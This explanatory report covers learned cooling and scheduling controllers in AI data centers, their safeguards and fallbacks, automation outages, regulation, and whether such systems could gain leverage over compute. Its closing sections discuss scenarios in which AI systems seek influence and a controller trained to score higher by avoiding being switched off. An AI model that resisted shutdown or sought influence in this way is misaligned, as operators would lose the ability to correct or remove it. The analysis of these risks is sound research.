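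Phaidra trained the controller in a simulation of an NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD, a standard cluster design, and then moved it to production hardware. Its *Creating AI agents for gigawatt-scale AI factories with NVIDIA Omniverse DSX Blueprint* (2025) compares three controllers as the load rises from 30% to 70%. The version trained only in simulation held temperatures steadier than the existing expert-tuned controls, and several hours of learning on the live system improved it further. Phaidra says this happened "without human intervention". Luo and colleagues published the limits on what BCOOLER could try while it learned on a working plant, but Phaidra's post gives no such limits for its controller.

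Operators can also slow the jump at its source. NVIDIA describes settings on its GB200 hardware that limit how fast power may rise and keep a minimum draw when work stops. They are meant to protect the electricity grid, but a slower rise would also give the cooling system more time to respond. The newer GB300 power supplies store energy and can cut peak grid demand by up to 30%. Storage alone doesn't give the cooling system more time, because the GPUs still produce heat just as suddenly.

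### The Phaidra, CoreWeave and NVIDIA tests

In March 2026, Phaidra announced results from production systems with NVIDIA, the cloud company CoreWeave and the data-center developer Applied Digital. The test sites included a DGX SuperPOD that was training language models and CoreWeave's GB200 NVL72 racks, each of which links 72 GPUs. In A/B tests, the companies compared the learned controller with what they call optimally tuned PID controllers under similar conditions. They claim the learned controller reduced temperature overshoot during sudden load increases by 75% to 80% and cut the effective response delay from minutes to under 10 seconds. Phaidra and CoreWeave said they were extending the software throughout CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet, but didn't give a schedule or the number of sites.

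As in BCOOLER's trials, the baseline was tuned, which strengthens the tests. But the PID controllers reacted to coolant temperature, while the learned controller also had rack power as an input. The announcement reports no test of a PID controller with the power formula added. Such a controller might achieve much of the 75% to 80% improvement, so the improvement can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

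Phaidra's published temperatures also vary. According to the product page, spikes of 5 to 6 °C fell to about 1 °C, which fits a reduction of about 80%. The January post, written as the log of an unnamed engineer at a 100 MW cluster, describes overshoot of 3 to 5 °C falling to less than 0.5 °C. That is a reduction of at least 83%, but the same post gives 80%. The differences may be due to rounding or to measurements from different sites.

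The four companies describe their method in a joint white paper, *AI Agents for Liquid-Cooled AI Factories*, which Phaidra distributes on its website. All four have an interest in the product's success, and a profile by Yespress lists NVIDIA among Phaidra's investors. GeekWire's report on the announcement included no independent measurements, and no outside group appears to have published a check of the results. The announcement does not give the number of load increases tested, the length of the trials or the spread of the results.

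It also gives no measured energy saving. The companies expect to save energy by running the coolant warmer, which reduces the load on the chillers. For example, if coolant must never exceed 40 °C, spikes of 5 °C above the setpoint require a setpoint of 35 °C, while spikes of 1 °C allow 39 °C. The companies say that a site could then use the freed power for more computing.

Using up that margin makes the original PID controls a weaker fallback. If the learned controller failed at a setpoint of 39 °C and the PID controls took over during a load increase, the coolant could reach 44 °C. The fallback would have to lower the setpoint or slow the GPUs, as well as take over the pumps and valves. Yespress mentions guardrails, a manual override and an automatic return to the original controls if the connection fails. Phaidra's announcement doesn't specify the allowed range of setpoints or what triggers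 a handover.

### What NVIDIA Mission Control may do during a leak

Liquid cooling also brings water-based coolant close to live electronics, so software has to respond quickly to a leak. NVIDIA sells Mission Control, a program for operating clusters of its AI racks. One rack described in its manual holds 18 compute trays, with a total of 72 GPUs, and 9 switch trays. Sensors inside the trays, along the rack's pipes and around the distribution units detect liquid.

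The default policy for a building counts the leaking devices and widens its response at fixed thresholds.

| Leaking devices | Default response |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Power off those devices |
| 3 in a rack | Power off the rack, cut its electrical supply and close its coolant valves |
| 5 in a row of racks | Power off the racks in the row |
| 7 in a room | Power off the racks in the room |
| 11 in a building | Power off the racks in the building |

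Read literally, the last rule would switch off an entire building if 11 of its perhaps thousands of trays leaked. Administrators can change or remove any rule. Rules they add have a default grace period of zero seconds, so they act before anyone can object.

Which system responds to a leak depends on where the leak is. According to an NVIDIA integration guide, a leaking compute tray's own management chip starts a shutdown timer, while Mission Control powers off a leaking switch tray and opens a ticket for an inspection. If Mission Control detects a leak affecting a whole rack, it immediately shuts off the rack's power shelves, which feed direct current to the trays. The building management system then opens the circuit breakers and closes the valves. The order matters because a rack that lost its coolant while running would overheat.

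Mission Control can't close the valves directly, so under NVIDIA's *BCM MQTT Point Interface Specification* (2025) it sends the building management system a request to isolate a rack, and that system reports when the isolation is active. The two programs exchange a signal every five seconds so that each can detect if the other stops responding. The customer supplies the building management system and could make it wait for a person's approval, although NVIDIA's guide recommends an automatic response. If a leak affects a whole row, the building management system cuts power to every rack in the row and shuts down the row's distribution unit.

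The response also includes stopping or moving jobs. The sequence depends on each site's policies and requirements (NVIDIA, 2026). Mission Control can isolate faulty hardware and restart interrupted jobs. According to NVIDIA's separate guide to its hardware-recovery feature, permissions can cap how many machines an action affects.

Despite names such as "autonomous recovery", the leak rules are simple counts and thresholds.

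| Response | How the software decides | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Phaidra changes a coolant setpoint before a spike | Learned controller | Supervise the system; no approval of each command described |
| Mission Control powers off leaking trays or racks | Fixed rules | Set the thresholds beforehand |
| Building management system cuts a rack's supply and coolant | Fixed rules, or a request from Mission Control | Configure the system beforehand |
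| Mission Control restarts a job | Automated; NVIDIA doesn't specify a learned method | Set permissions and policies |
| A leak sensor appears faulty | Software flags the fault | Inspect the equipment on site |

Mission Control also has a feature that predicts power use and caps the power of active components. NVIDIA's manual doesn't specify whether the prediction uses machine learning. None of these descriptions connects the feature to the leak rules.

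### Checking a controller in a digital twin

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing controllers on a digital twin before using them in the plant. A digital twin is a simulation that uses sensor readings to keep matching a real site. The team is from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Chinese company Alibaba.

Their system stores several controllers trained by different reinforcement-learning methods. Live data updates the twin, the twin predicts how each candidate would behave, and an expert checks the result before deployment. To make the simulation fast enough, the team combines physical laws with models fitted to data. Training minimizes

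total error = data error + λ × physics error

where λ sets how heavily to penalize predictions that break the physical laws. A purely physical simulation of airflow is often too slow for live control, while a purely data-driven model can fail in conditions missing from the records.

Zhang and colleagues report energy savings of up to 4.09% over conventional control with no breach of the site's service requirements. Their summary mentions case studies on a real data center's cooling system, which could mean live tests or simulations of that system, so the summary alone doesn't show that the savings were achieved in the field. The result also concerns data-center cooling in general, so it doesn't establish a saving for liquid-cooled GPUs.

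Testing a controller on the same digital twin used to train it can miss the twin's errors. If the twin underestimates how hot one rack gets, training may favor settings that undercool that rack, and those settings will pass the test. A separately built model or a short trial on a few racks would be more likely to reveal the error. An expert can review the controller's predicted behavior before it goes live, but can't review every setpoint it later sends within seconds of a load increase.

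### Reinforcement learning and language models in simulated plants

*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test environment built from a detailed simulation of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Some reinforcement-learning controllers set the coolant's temperature and flow and adjust the valves that divide it among groups of servers, while others control the cooling towers.

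The tower controllers are rewarded with the negative of the towers' power use. The server controllers are rewarded with the negative of the server temperatures, so they always score higher for cooling the servers further, even if the servers are already cool enough. Frontier has about 10,000 server groups, and training a single controller for the whole system failed to produce reliable estimates of long-run reward. Naug and colleagues therefore trained the tower and server controllers separately. They also constrained the valve shares to add up to 1, so that the controller couldn't send out more coolant than the pump delivered.

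They then trained a language model to imitate the finished controller and explain its actions in words. These explanations may help an operator, but they don't prove why the model chose a setting, because a language model can give a plausible reason for an action it merely copied. They also converted the controllers into decision trees, whose rules an engineer can read directly. All of these experiments ran in the simulation, not on Frontier itself.

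*DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the reward function that defines good control. Reinforcement learning then trains controllers for a range of server loads and temperature limits. A second neural network learns from these controllers to generate the weights of a new one when conditions change. For example, if an operator raises the number of servers per rack from 10 to 15, the system can produce a controller without days of retraining.

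In tests on five kinds of task, DCoPilot's average temperature violation stayed below 0.2 °C, compared with 0.77 to 8.78 °C for the alternatives. During a simulated 40-day run, controllers that needed retraining let temperatures stray as much as 4 °C outside the limits after a change. These results also come only from simulation, and the simulated sites used air cooling. DCoPilot interpolates between conditions covered in training, so a new type of liquid-cooled rack could fall outside its range.

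### How long a rack can run without coolant flow

Most estimates of how quickly chips overheat after the pumps stop come from vendors. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* warns that a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second. Introl's *Liquid Cooling vs Air* (2025) gives less than 10 seconds at full load but cites no source. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) says only that dense AI systems reach critical temperatures in seconds. Vertiv and Schneider Electric sell equipment to prevent such failures, so they have a reason to stress the danger.

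A rough calculation supports the estimate that a GPU reaches its temperature limit within seconds of losing coolant flow. For a 1 kW GPU whose cold plate contains 0.5 kg of copper and 50 ml of water, warming the plate and water by 1 °C takes about 400 joules. Without flow, they heat up by about 2.5 °C a second, so a GPU that starts 25 °C below its limit has about 10 seconds. A chip already near its limit, or one whose heat spreads poorly into the plate, would have less time.

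Independent evidence also points to a serious risk. *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, by Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, found that a cooling failure could shut down a data center, though it tested older servers with conventional processors. An executive at NTT Global Data Centers, which has more than 200 MW of liquid-cooled capacity, said in DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking* that operators have much less time to respond when liquid stops flowing than when older cooling fails. He also said the company's deployments had not had a major failure.

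If an alarm takes 2 of the 10 seconds to reach an operator, 8 remain to read it, identify the cause and restore the flow, which in practice is too little for human override. Spare pumps therefore have to start automatically, and all pumps need backup power, which Vertiv says most installations lack. If these safeguards fail, the GPUs' own protection shuts them down. That usually saves the chips but stops the job, and nearby parts such as memory may not have the same protection.

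Operators can have more time to correct a bad command from a learned controller if coolant keeps flowing. A supply temperature set 2 °C too high would warm the loop gradually, and an operator might have minutes to switch the controller off. Holding the flow at 71 liters a minute while a rack's power rose to 135 kW would leave much less time, because the coolant would heat up within a single pass through the rack. An automatic minimum flow tied to rack power could block that command before it took effect.

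## 2019 to 2026: failures of data-center automation and the rules set from outside

The problems with learned controllers described so far include temperature limit violations, killed tasks and a lifetime model that Borg was calling incorrectly. None of the accounts includes an outage caused by a learned cooling or scheduling system.

The published accounts are weak evidence that the systems are safe, because most come from the companies that built or sold the software, and many cover only a few weeks or months. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) report in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* that few operators have experience with AI built for data centers, and that those who do rarely share their results for fear of helping competitors. Outage reports may also omit the controller's role. If a learned system has been running the coolant warmer and a pump then breaks,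 the company may report only a pump failure. When a fallback controller takes over in time, customers notice nothing and the company has little reason to publish anything.

Serious outages are also so rare that a clean record is weak evidence of safety. In the survey, 47% of operators had an outage with some impact in the past three years, and a tenth of those, or about 5% of all operators, had one that was serious or severe. If ten operators used learned controllers for three years and the software doubled this risk, there would still be a roughly 60% chance that none of them had an additional serious outage.

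Conventional automation has a better-documented record, because cloud companies publish detailed reports on their largest outages.

### Google, June 2019: one maintenance event, several locations

On June 2, 2019, planned maintenance at one Google site cut off much of the company's network in the Americas. Before maintenance such as a power supply change, Google's cluster management software moves jobs off the affected machines, or stops the jobs and restarts them later. Some of these jobs control the network by working out how to route traffic between sites.

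Google Cloud (2019) attributes the failure to two normally harmless settings and a bug. Engineers had configured the network-control jobs to stop during maintenance, and had marked the software running those jobs as eligible for a rare type of maintenance event. The bug let the maintenance program stop several clusters at once, even in different locations. At 11:45 Pacific time, the program listed the clusters to stop for work at a single site. The list included network-control jobs for other sites, and the program stopped them all.

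Google had prepared for a loss of network control in two ways. Each location ran several independent copies of the cluster management software so that the failure of one would not matter, but the faulty command reached all of them. The network could also "fail static", meaning it could keep running for a while on its last known routes. It did so for a few minutes, then dropped routes between the affected locations, and the remaining links became congested.

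Monitoring alerted engineers within two minutes, but they did not find the cause and halt the automation until 13:01. Their diagnostic tools relied on the same congested network, and some engineers traveled to secure facilities built for such emergencies. Engineers also had to rebuild and redistribute configuration data that the stopped jobs had lost. In three regions, the software that manages customers' encrypted connections had entered a fail-safe state, which blocks changes that might be wrong, and it stayed there until engineers intervened. Full service returned at 16:10, almost four and a half hours after the outage began.

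Virtual machines in four cloud regions (Northern Virginia, Los Angeles, Montreal and São Paulo) were unreachable during the outage. YouTube's global views fell by 10%, according to Data Center Frontier. Regions in Europe and Asia avoided the congestion.

Google promised to store the configuration permanently and to let the network run longer without its control jobs. It also said the cluster management software would reject any request to stop jobs in several locations at once, "regardless of origin". This check is a better fix than repairing the maintenance program alone, because it would also stop the same command from another program or a person.

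### AWS, October 2025: a check that was out of date

The outage at Amazon's cloud company, AWS, began in the software that updates its DNS records. DNS is the internet's directory, which turns a service's name into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) describes two programs that maintain the records for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. A planner writes plans that say which machines should receive traffic. Three independent copies of a second program, the enactor, put the plans into effect. Late on October 19, these programs interfered with one another:

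1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into long delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile, the planner produced many newer plans, and a second enactor applied one of them.
3. The first enactor, still relying on its earlier check, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second enactor's clean-up routine deleted the old plan, which was now the active one, and removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

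The three enactors were supposed to keep the system working if one failed. But the deletion left the records in a state that none of the enactors could update, so people had to repair the records by hand.

Engineers identified DNS as the source within 50 minutes and restored the records after 2 hours and 37 minutes. The disruption lasted 14 and a half hours because other automation failed as the database recovered. AWS's virtual-machine service, EC2, uses a program that holds a lease on each physical server and has to renew it every few minutes. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was down. When the database returned, the program tried to renew them all, but its attempts timed out before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., engineers limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines, and by 5:28 the program had renewed every lease.

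By then, network settings for new virtual machines were backlogged. Load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, run health checks and stop sending traffic to anything that fails. They began testing virtual machines whose settings had not yet arrived, so the checks alternated between failing and passing, and the load balancers repeatedly removed working capacity and put it back. The extra load slowed the health checks and triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. The connection errors ended after engineers turned off this failover at 9:36 a.m. Virtual machines that were running before the outage stayed healthy throughout.

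The outage also stopped customers from opening support cases. The support site moved to another region, as designed. It could work without the program that supplies account information if that program failed, but the program instead kept returning invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate users.

AWS disabled the DNS planner and enactors worldwide until it could fix them. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover. Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* draws lessons from the outage for autonomous AI agents. The comparison is reasonable as a warning about how far an automated mistake can spread, but the AWS programs followed fixed rules, so the outage is not evidence of how often learned systems make mistakes.

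### Microsoft, August 2023: chillers that did not restart

Microsoft's failure in Sydney began with a brief drop in the utility's voltage at 6:41 p.m. local time on August 30, according to the timeline in Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023). By 6:43, five chillers had failed to restart. Monitoring showed storage and database failures at 8:30. Staff restarted the chillers several times, but by 9:15 they still weren't running steadily, and at 9:34 Microsoft decided to shut down equipment in the two affected halls.

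The chillers' ability to restart after a power disturbance was the first safeguard, and people who could reset them were the second. Microsoft's preliminary review said that the site had too few staff that night. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft blames insufficient staff and faulty chillers for Australia outage* (2023) reports that three people were on site and that Microsoft later raised the number to seven. Data Center Dynamics reports that a Microsoft executive later corrected this, saying that the three were only those available to reset chillers. A better emergency procedure, with a restart sequence based on the plant's operating mode, might have helped more than extra people.

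Shutting down the halls protected the hardware, but some services were offline for up to 46 hours (Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft says insufficient staff numbers contributed to Azure outage in Sydney*). The physical fault was confined to one data center, but it affected the airline Jetstar and several banks, as Information Age reported. Australia's electricity market operator also declared a major incident for its applications hosted in the data center (WattClarity, 2023).

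### Which lessons apply to learned control

Google's promise to reject dangerous requests regardless of their source applies to learned control too. A building management system that checks every cooling command does the same job, and works equally well whether a neural network or an ordinary bug produced the command. But checking commands one at a time would not have prevented Google's outage, because stopping one cluster was acceptable and the harm came from stopping so many together. A company that runs learned controllers at many sites would therefore also need to limit how many sites can receive a new model or change their settings at the same time.

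AWS's problem with an outdated check could also occur in cooling, where a setpoint based on ten-minute-old readings can pass a range check and still be wrong for the current load. The SOL framework guards against this by giving predictions expiry times. The problem at the support site is harder to prevent, because a fallback that starts when a controller stops responding won't start when the controller sends plausible but wrong values. Google's eight safeguards for its 2018 cooling controller include monitoring for broken limits, which would catch some of these errors, but only after a reading had crossed a limit.

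A fallback also has to last long enough for people to find the problem. Google's network could run without its control jobs for several minutes, but finding the cause took 76 minutes. Rule-based cooling can run a plant indefinitely if the plant still has its normal temperature margins. The risk is greater if the operator has used a learned controller to reduce those margins.

Learned systems may need quite different repairs. AWS could trace its fault through a short sequence of events and correct the code. A neural network that picks a bad setpoint may have no faulty line of code to correct, so engineers have to retrain it, restrict it or switch it off, often without knowing exactly why it failed.

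A cooling mistake would also spread less widely than the two software outages did, because a cooling controller normally works on one plant. A cluster scheduler is more like Google's maintenance program, since the same code runs in many places. The Sydney outage is less relevant to both kinds of controller. Software that chooses temperatures can't by itself fix a chiller that won't stay on. The main lesson is that a learned cooling controller should hand over to the fallback after such a disturbance, because its training data probably contain few examples of a partly working plant.

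### The EU AI Act and data-center controllers

The EU's AI Act requires measures such as risk management, logging and human oversight for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. One entry in its Annex III covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity (according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard).

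Recital 55 of the Act describes these safety components as directly protecting the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, without being necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm control in cloud computing centers. A cooling optimizer fits this description poorly because its purpose is to save energy. It is less clear whether the optimizer is "necessary", since a data center can't run without cooling but can run without the optimizer if a fallback controller is available.

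The Commission published draft guidance in May 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three conditions for this entry to apply. The system must be intended as a safety component, concern the management and operation of the listed infrastructure, and be used by an organization designated as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one company but not at another. The draft excludes systems that only optimize performance, efficiency or cost. It also excludes software that predicts network load, and a maintenance tool for gas pipelines where independent safety systems keep working.

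The first row of the table is the Commission's example. The other rows apply the draft's reasoning to the kinds of systems described earlier, assuming the user is a designated critical entity.

| System | Role in physical protection | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-alarm control in a cloud computing center | Direct | High-risk |
| Learned cooling optimizer with independent limits and a fallback | Indirect | Probably not high-risk |
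| Learned lifetime predictions for placing virtual machines | None | Not high-risk |
| Predictions of which servers to slow when power runs short | Indirect, since hardware protects the circuit | Probably not high-risk |
| Learned leak detector that shuts down racks | Direct | Probably high-risk |

NVIDIA's leak rules protect equipment directly, but the Act doesn't treat rules written entirely by people as AI. If an operator removed a cooling plant's independent limits and relied on the learned controller to keep temperatures safe, the case for classifying the controller as high-risk would be stronger.

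Software that optimizes a whole site's cooling is probably outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category because, on McCann FitzGerald's account, the infrastructure entry requires direct protection. The best argument for including it is that it could do damage if it failed. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system with no safety purpose can still count as a safety component if its malfunction would endanger health, safety or property, and overheating can damage servers. The law firm Slaughter and May gives the example of software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently but could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire if it malfunctioned. That example concerns the Act's separate route for regulated products, which also requires that the product need a third-party safety assessment. A manufacturer that builds a learned controller into a chiller should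 check this route as well.

The duties for infrastructure systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but will now apply from December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030. Daily retraining on new data would probably not count as such a change, but letting a controller run more equipment might.

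Unlike the Act, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not legally binding, and they acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Advice from security agencies

On December 3, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries published advice that fits cooling systems more closely, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, and the definition expressly includes building management systems. The advice therefore covers cooling controls but not software that only places computing jobs.

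The agencies recommend asking first whether an established technology would do the job. If an operator chooses AI, they advise limiting how much it actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also advise setting thresholds at which a process returns to conventional automation or manual control. They recommend sending data out of the control network instead of giving AI software a permanent connection into it, which an attacker could use. Several of the systems described earlier follow only some of this advice.

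| Advice | System that fits | System that fits less well |
|---|---|---|
| Limit active control without a person in the loop | Amazon's rooftop system, which displayed recommendations | Google's 2018 controller, which acted without approval |
| Provide a return to conventional control | BCOOLER, which handed over to the old program | Lazic and colleagues' experiment, whose paper mentions no automatic fallback |
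| Avoid a permanent connection into the control network | Zhan and colleagues' policy, which ran on a server inside the data center | Google's 2018 controller, which sent commands from the cloud |
| Test thoroughly before using a live plant | Phaidra's controller, first trained in simulation | BCOOLER, which learned much of what it needed on working plants |

Some of these conflicts are hard to avoid. BCOOLER's early networks learned too little from old records, and nobody had an accurate simulator of its plants. A person also can't approve each change in a liquid-cooled cluster, because coolant problems can develop within seconds. The agencies allow active AI control in some cases, and suggest that a person can step in based on safety thresholds and readings from other sensors.

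They are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. Microsoft needed people to restart chillers by hand in Sydney, which might be harder for a team that had spent years watching a learned controller.

The agencies state that following this advice is voluntary and that it doesn't override existing legal duties. They also say that current international technical standards for AI mostly concern ordinary computer systems, so operators have few detailed standards to follow for a learned cooling controller.

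### What operators would let AI decide

In a survey in April and May 2026, Uptime Institute asked data-center owners and operators which operational decisions they would allow an adequately trained AI system to make.

| Decision or task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
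| Controlling equipment, such as cooling setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

About 600 people answered the question each year, so the four-point fall for setpoints could be chance. The gap between tasks is much larger than any change over time. Donnellan and colleagues describe the setpoint option as working within preset ranges, which is roughly the authority Google gave its controller in 2018. Fewer than a third of operators would allow this in 2026.

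Earlier Uptime surveys showed a steeper decline in trust, according to IEEE Spectrum. The share of operators who would not trust a trained AI system to run data-center operations rose from 24% in 2022 to 42% in 2024. The question was about running operations in general, and people who reject that may still accept help with alarms.

The 2026 question didn't specify a type of AI. Donnellan and colleagues suggest that operators are basing their views on reports about consumer chatbots, which have little in common with a model that predicts water temperatures. The sample also covers the whole industry, where the most common rack draws only 4 to 5 kW, so it may not represent the companies that run the largest AI clusters.

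Operators were much more confident in their sensors, with more than 90% very or mostly confident that their operational data was accurate. A learned controller depends on that accuracy, but both Gao's project and BCOOLER's trials encountered faulty readings.

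## Whether such control gives AI systems power over compute

A learned controller affects computing infrastructure whenever it moves a valve or chooses a server, but this does not by itself give it leverage. A supplier has leverage over an operator if the operator will make concessions to keep what the supplier provides. Some researchers argue that AI systems could gain this kind of influence without anyone planning it, while others expect people and companies to stay in control. Both groups write mostly about AI in general, so applying their arguments to cooling and scheduling requires some inference.

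### Dependence without a power grab

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work. If machines did that work better and more cheaply, the need would disappear. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that delegated to AI, and people would stop investing in skills that software would soon replace. People's overall influence could shrink without "a deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems", even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

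Parts of this resemble what happened in data centers, where people handed authority to software for convenience. Google's operators asked for the software to control cooling directly because carrying out its advice by hand was tiring, and Google later turned Autopilot on by default for new jobs.

The competitive pressure looks weaker, at least in cooling. If electricity made up a fifth of an operator's costs, a controller that cut the site's energy use by 1.2% would lower total costs by about 0.24%. A rival could forgo that saving and stay in business. Fewer than a third of the operators in Uptime's 2026 survey would let AI control equipment settings such as cooling setpoints, so most evidently don't feel forced to. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and says they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Delegation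 to AI in data centers has been less steady. Google planned in 2018 to widen its cooling controller's range, but doesn't appear to have said whether it did.

The AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano is more concerned with many systems failing together. In *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), he imagines a society that could no longer recover from "a correlated automation failure", and warns that reducing its dependence on automation beforehand might be very expensive. He also thinks training could produce systems that seek influence, since performing well in training is a good way to gain influence.

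Correlated failure is a bigger risk for schedulers than for cooling controllers because schedulers share code across a fleet, though a regional heat wave could affect several cooling plants at once. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in critical infrastructure, warns that shared models and cloud services can spread failures between systems. But the engineers who release updates control the ability to change a whole fleet at once, and they can undo a mistake the same way.

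Christiano's scenario also involves much more capable software. A summary of the online discussion of his post includes the heading *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*. A network that outputs fan speeds is narrow, so his account is a better guide to what later systems might do than to what this kind of network does.

### Why a narrow controller has little leverage

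Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without becoming independent actors. They reject the view of AI as something like "a separate species". According to a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they place control mainly with people and organizations, and expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

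A data center's dependence on a learned controller would give the controller leverage only if it had some way to withhold its work and an objective that withholding would serve. "The mere fact of dependence creates leverage," according to a Just Security article about countries that rely on others for chips and rare minerals. In that setting, one government can threaten to stop exports unless another gives way. A data center depends far more on its pumps than on any learned controller, yet a pump has no leverage because it can't make its work conditional on anything.

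BCOOLER was built to minimize energy use, and none of its 12 settings operated the switch that returned the plant to the old program.

Training could in principle reward a controller for staying in charge. Zhan and colleagues' reward formula includes a constant that keeps the reward positive at every step, so a policy trained on examples of being switched off could score higher by avoiding that. Their training records came from the older controllers, so they contained no such examples. Even with such examples, the policy could only change fan speeds and valve openings, and the obvious way to use those to avoid being switched off is to keep the room within its limits.

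Narrow software can still do harm by optimizing a badly chosen measure, a problem Christiano also describes. For example, a controller rewarded only for lowering PUE could shift cooling work onto the servers' own fans. Engineers who noticed this could fix it by changing the measure.

### Faster AI development

Better infrastructure could also speed up work on AI itself. Computing is the largest expense for AI companies, according to IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, which cites a report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on computing as on salaries. Small efficiency gains are therefore worth a lot of money.

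AlphaEvolve comes closest to a feedback loop, because it has cut 1% from the training time of the Gemini models it runs on. Novikov and colleagues also credit it with speeding up FlashAttention, a routine used in language models, by up to 32.5%.

Such a loop accelerates only if each round of savings leads to a larger one. Suppose the first round saves a, and every later round saves r times as much as the one before. If r is less than 1, the savings add up to roughly

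a / (1 − r)

If the first saving is 1% and each later saving is half the one before (r = 0.5), the total approaches 2%, however many rounds follow. If r is 1, each round adds another 1%. The savings grow from round to round only if r is above 1. Google DeepMind's announcement doesn't report whether the improved training made AlphaEvolve better at finding further savings, so r is unknown.

The gains so far are also small next to the growth in spending. IAPS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers has doubled almost every year since 2019. At that pace, spending grows by 1% about every five days, so a one-time 1% cut in training time is roughly equivalent to five days of spending growth.

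Even a much faster loop wouldn't by itself give the scheduler power. The Borg formula makes room on servers, but people decide which jobs to run there, so the benefit goes to Google. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. The Borg formula, which recovers 0.7% of the fleet, would score zero on both measures.

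### The cost of switching a system off

The argument about dependence is easier to test by asking what an operator would lose if it switched a system off and used the fallback. An operator that would lose little can remove the system at any time. A large loss wouldn't prove that the software has leverage, but it would give managers a reason to tolerate problems they would otherwise stop.

BCOOLER's alternate-day trials directly measured the extra energy used after switching back to the old program. BCOOLER saved 9% of the plant's energy at one site and 13% at the other, so each switch back raised energy use by about 10% and 15%, respectively. The trials also confirmed every other day that the fallback worked.

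If Google stopped using Autopilot's learned recommender, the extra memory it would have to reserve would depend heavily on the replacement. Under the learned recommender, an average of 23% of the memory limit goes unused, so a job that typically peaks at 10 GB needs a limit of 13.0 GB. The same job needs 14.5 GB under the moving-window recommender, which leaves 31% unused, and 18.5 GB under engineers' soft limits, which typically leave 46% unused. The reservation therefore grows by 12% if Google drops only the machine learning, and by 43% if engineers set all the limits. Autopilot managed 48% of the fleet in 2020, so those increases come to about 6% and 20% of all reserved memory.

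| Switched off | Replacement | Approximate continuing cost |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's Borg formula | The previous formula | 0.7% of computing resources |
| Google's 2018 cooling controller | Backup rules | 1.2% of energy at the illustrative site |
| Autopilot's learned recommender | Moving window | 6% more reserved memory |
| All of Autopilot | Engineers' soft limits | 20% more reserved memory |
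| Microsoft's predictions, after it has added servers | Slowing whole servers | 6% of servers, or more frequent slowing |

The Autopilot figures are rough upper estimates. They rest on the assumptions that all its jobs used the learned recommender, that memory followed the same 48% share, and that an average job is typical. They still differ greatly from the figure for the Borg formula. Google could give up 0.7% of its computing resources with little disruption, but finding a fifth more memory would mean buying machines or turning away work.

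Google could make the change less disruptive by freezing every limit at its latest value. Autopilot made no changes on about 70% of job-days, so most jobs would run normally on the first day. After that, the limits would gradually stop matching demand, and engineers would have to adjust them by hand.

The Microsoft row shows how a system can become harder to switch off after it is installed. The system's predictions let the company cut a server's share of the power budget to 87.9% of the original, compared with 93.8% for the older method. Switching the predictions off has almost no effect before Microsoft adds servers to use the freed power. After that, returning to the power budget acceptable under the older method would mean turning off about 6% of the servers (1 − 87.9/93.8).

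### Costs that an average leaves out

Averages can hide how hard it is to switch away from learned cooling at peak demand. Suppose a site has a 100 MW supply, and the operator has used the energy saved by learned cooling to power more servers. On a mild night, switching to the backup rules adds 1.2 MW of load, which the supply can easily cover. On the hottest afternoon, the site may already be drawing the full 100 MW, so the operator would have to stop jobs before changing controllers. Liquid-cooled clusters could have the same problem if their coolant runs so warm that ordinary controls can't handle a sudden jump in load.

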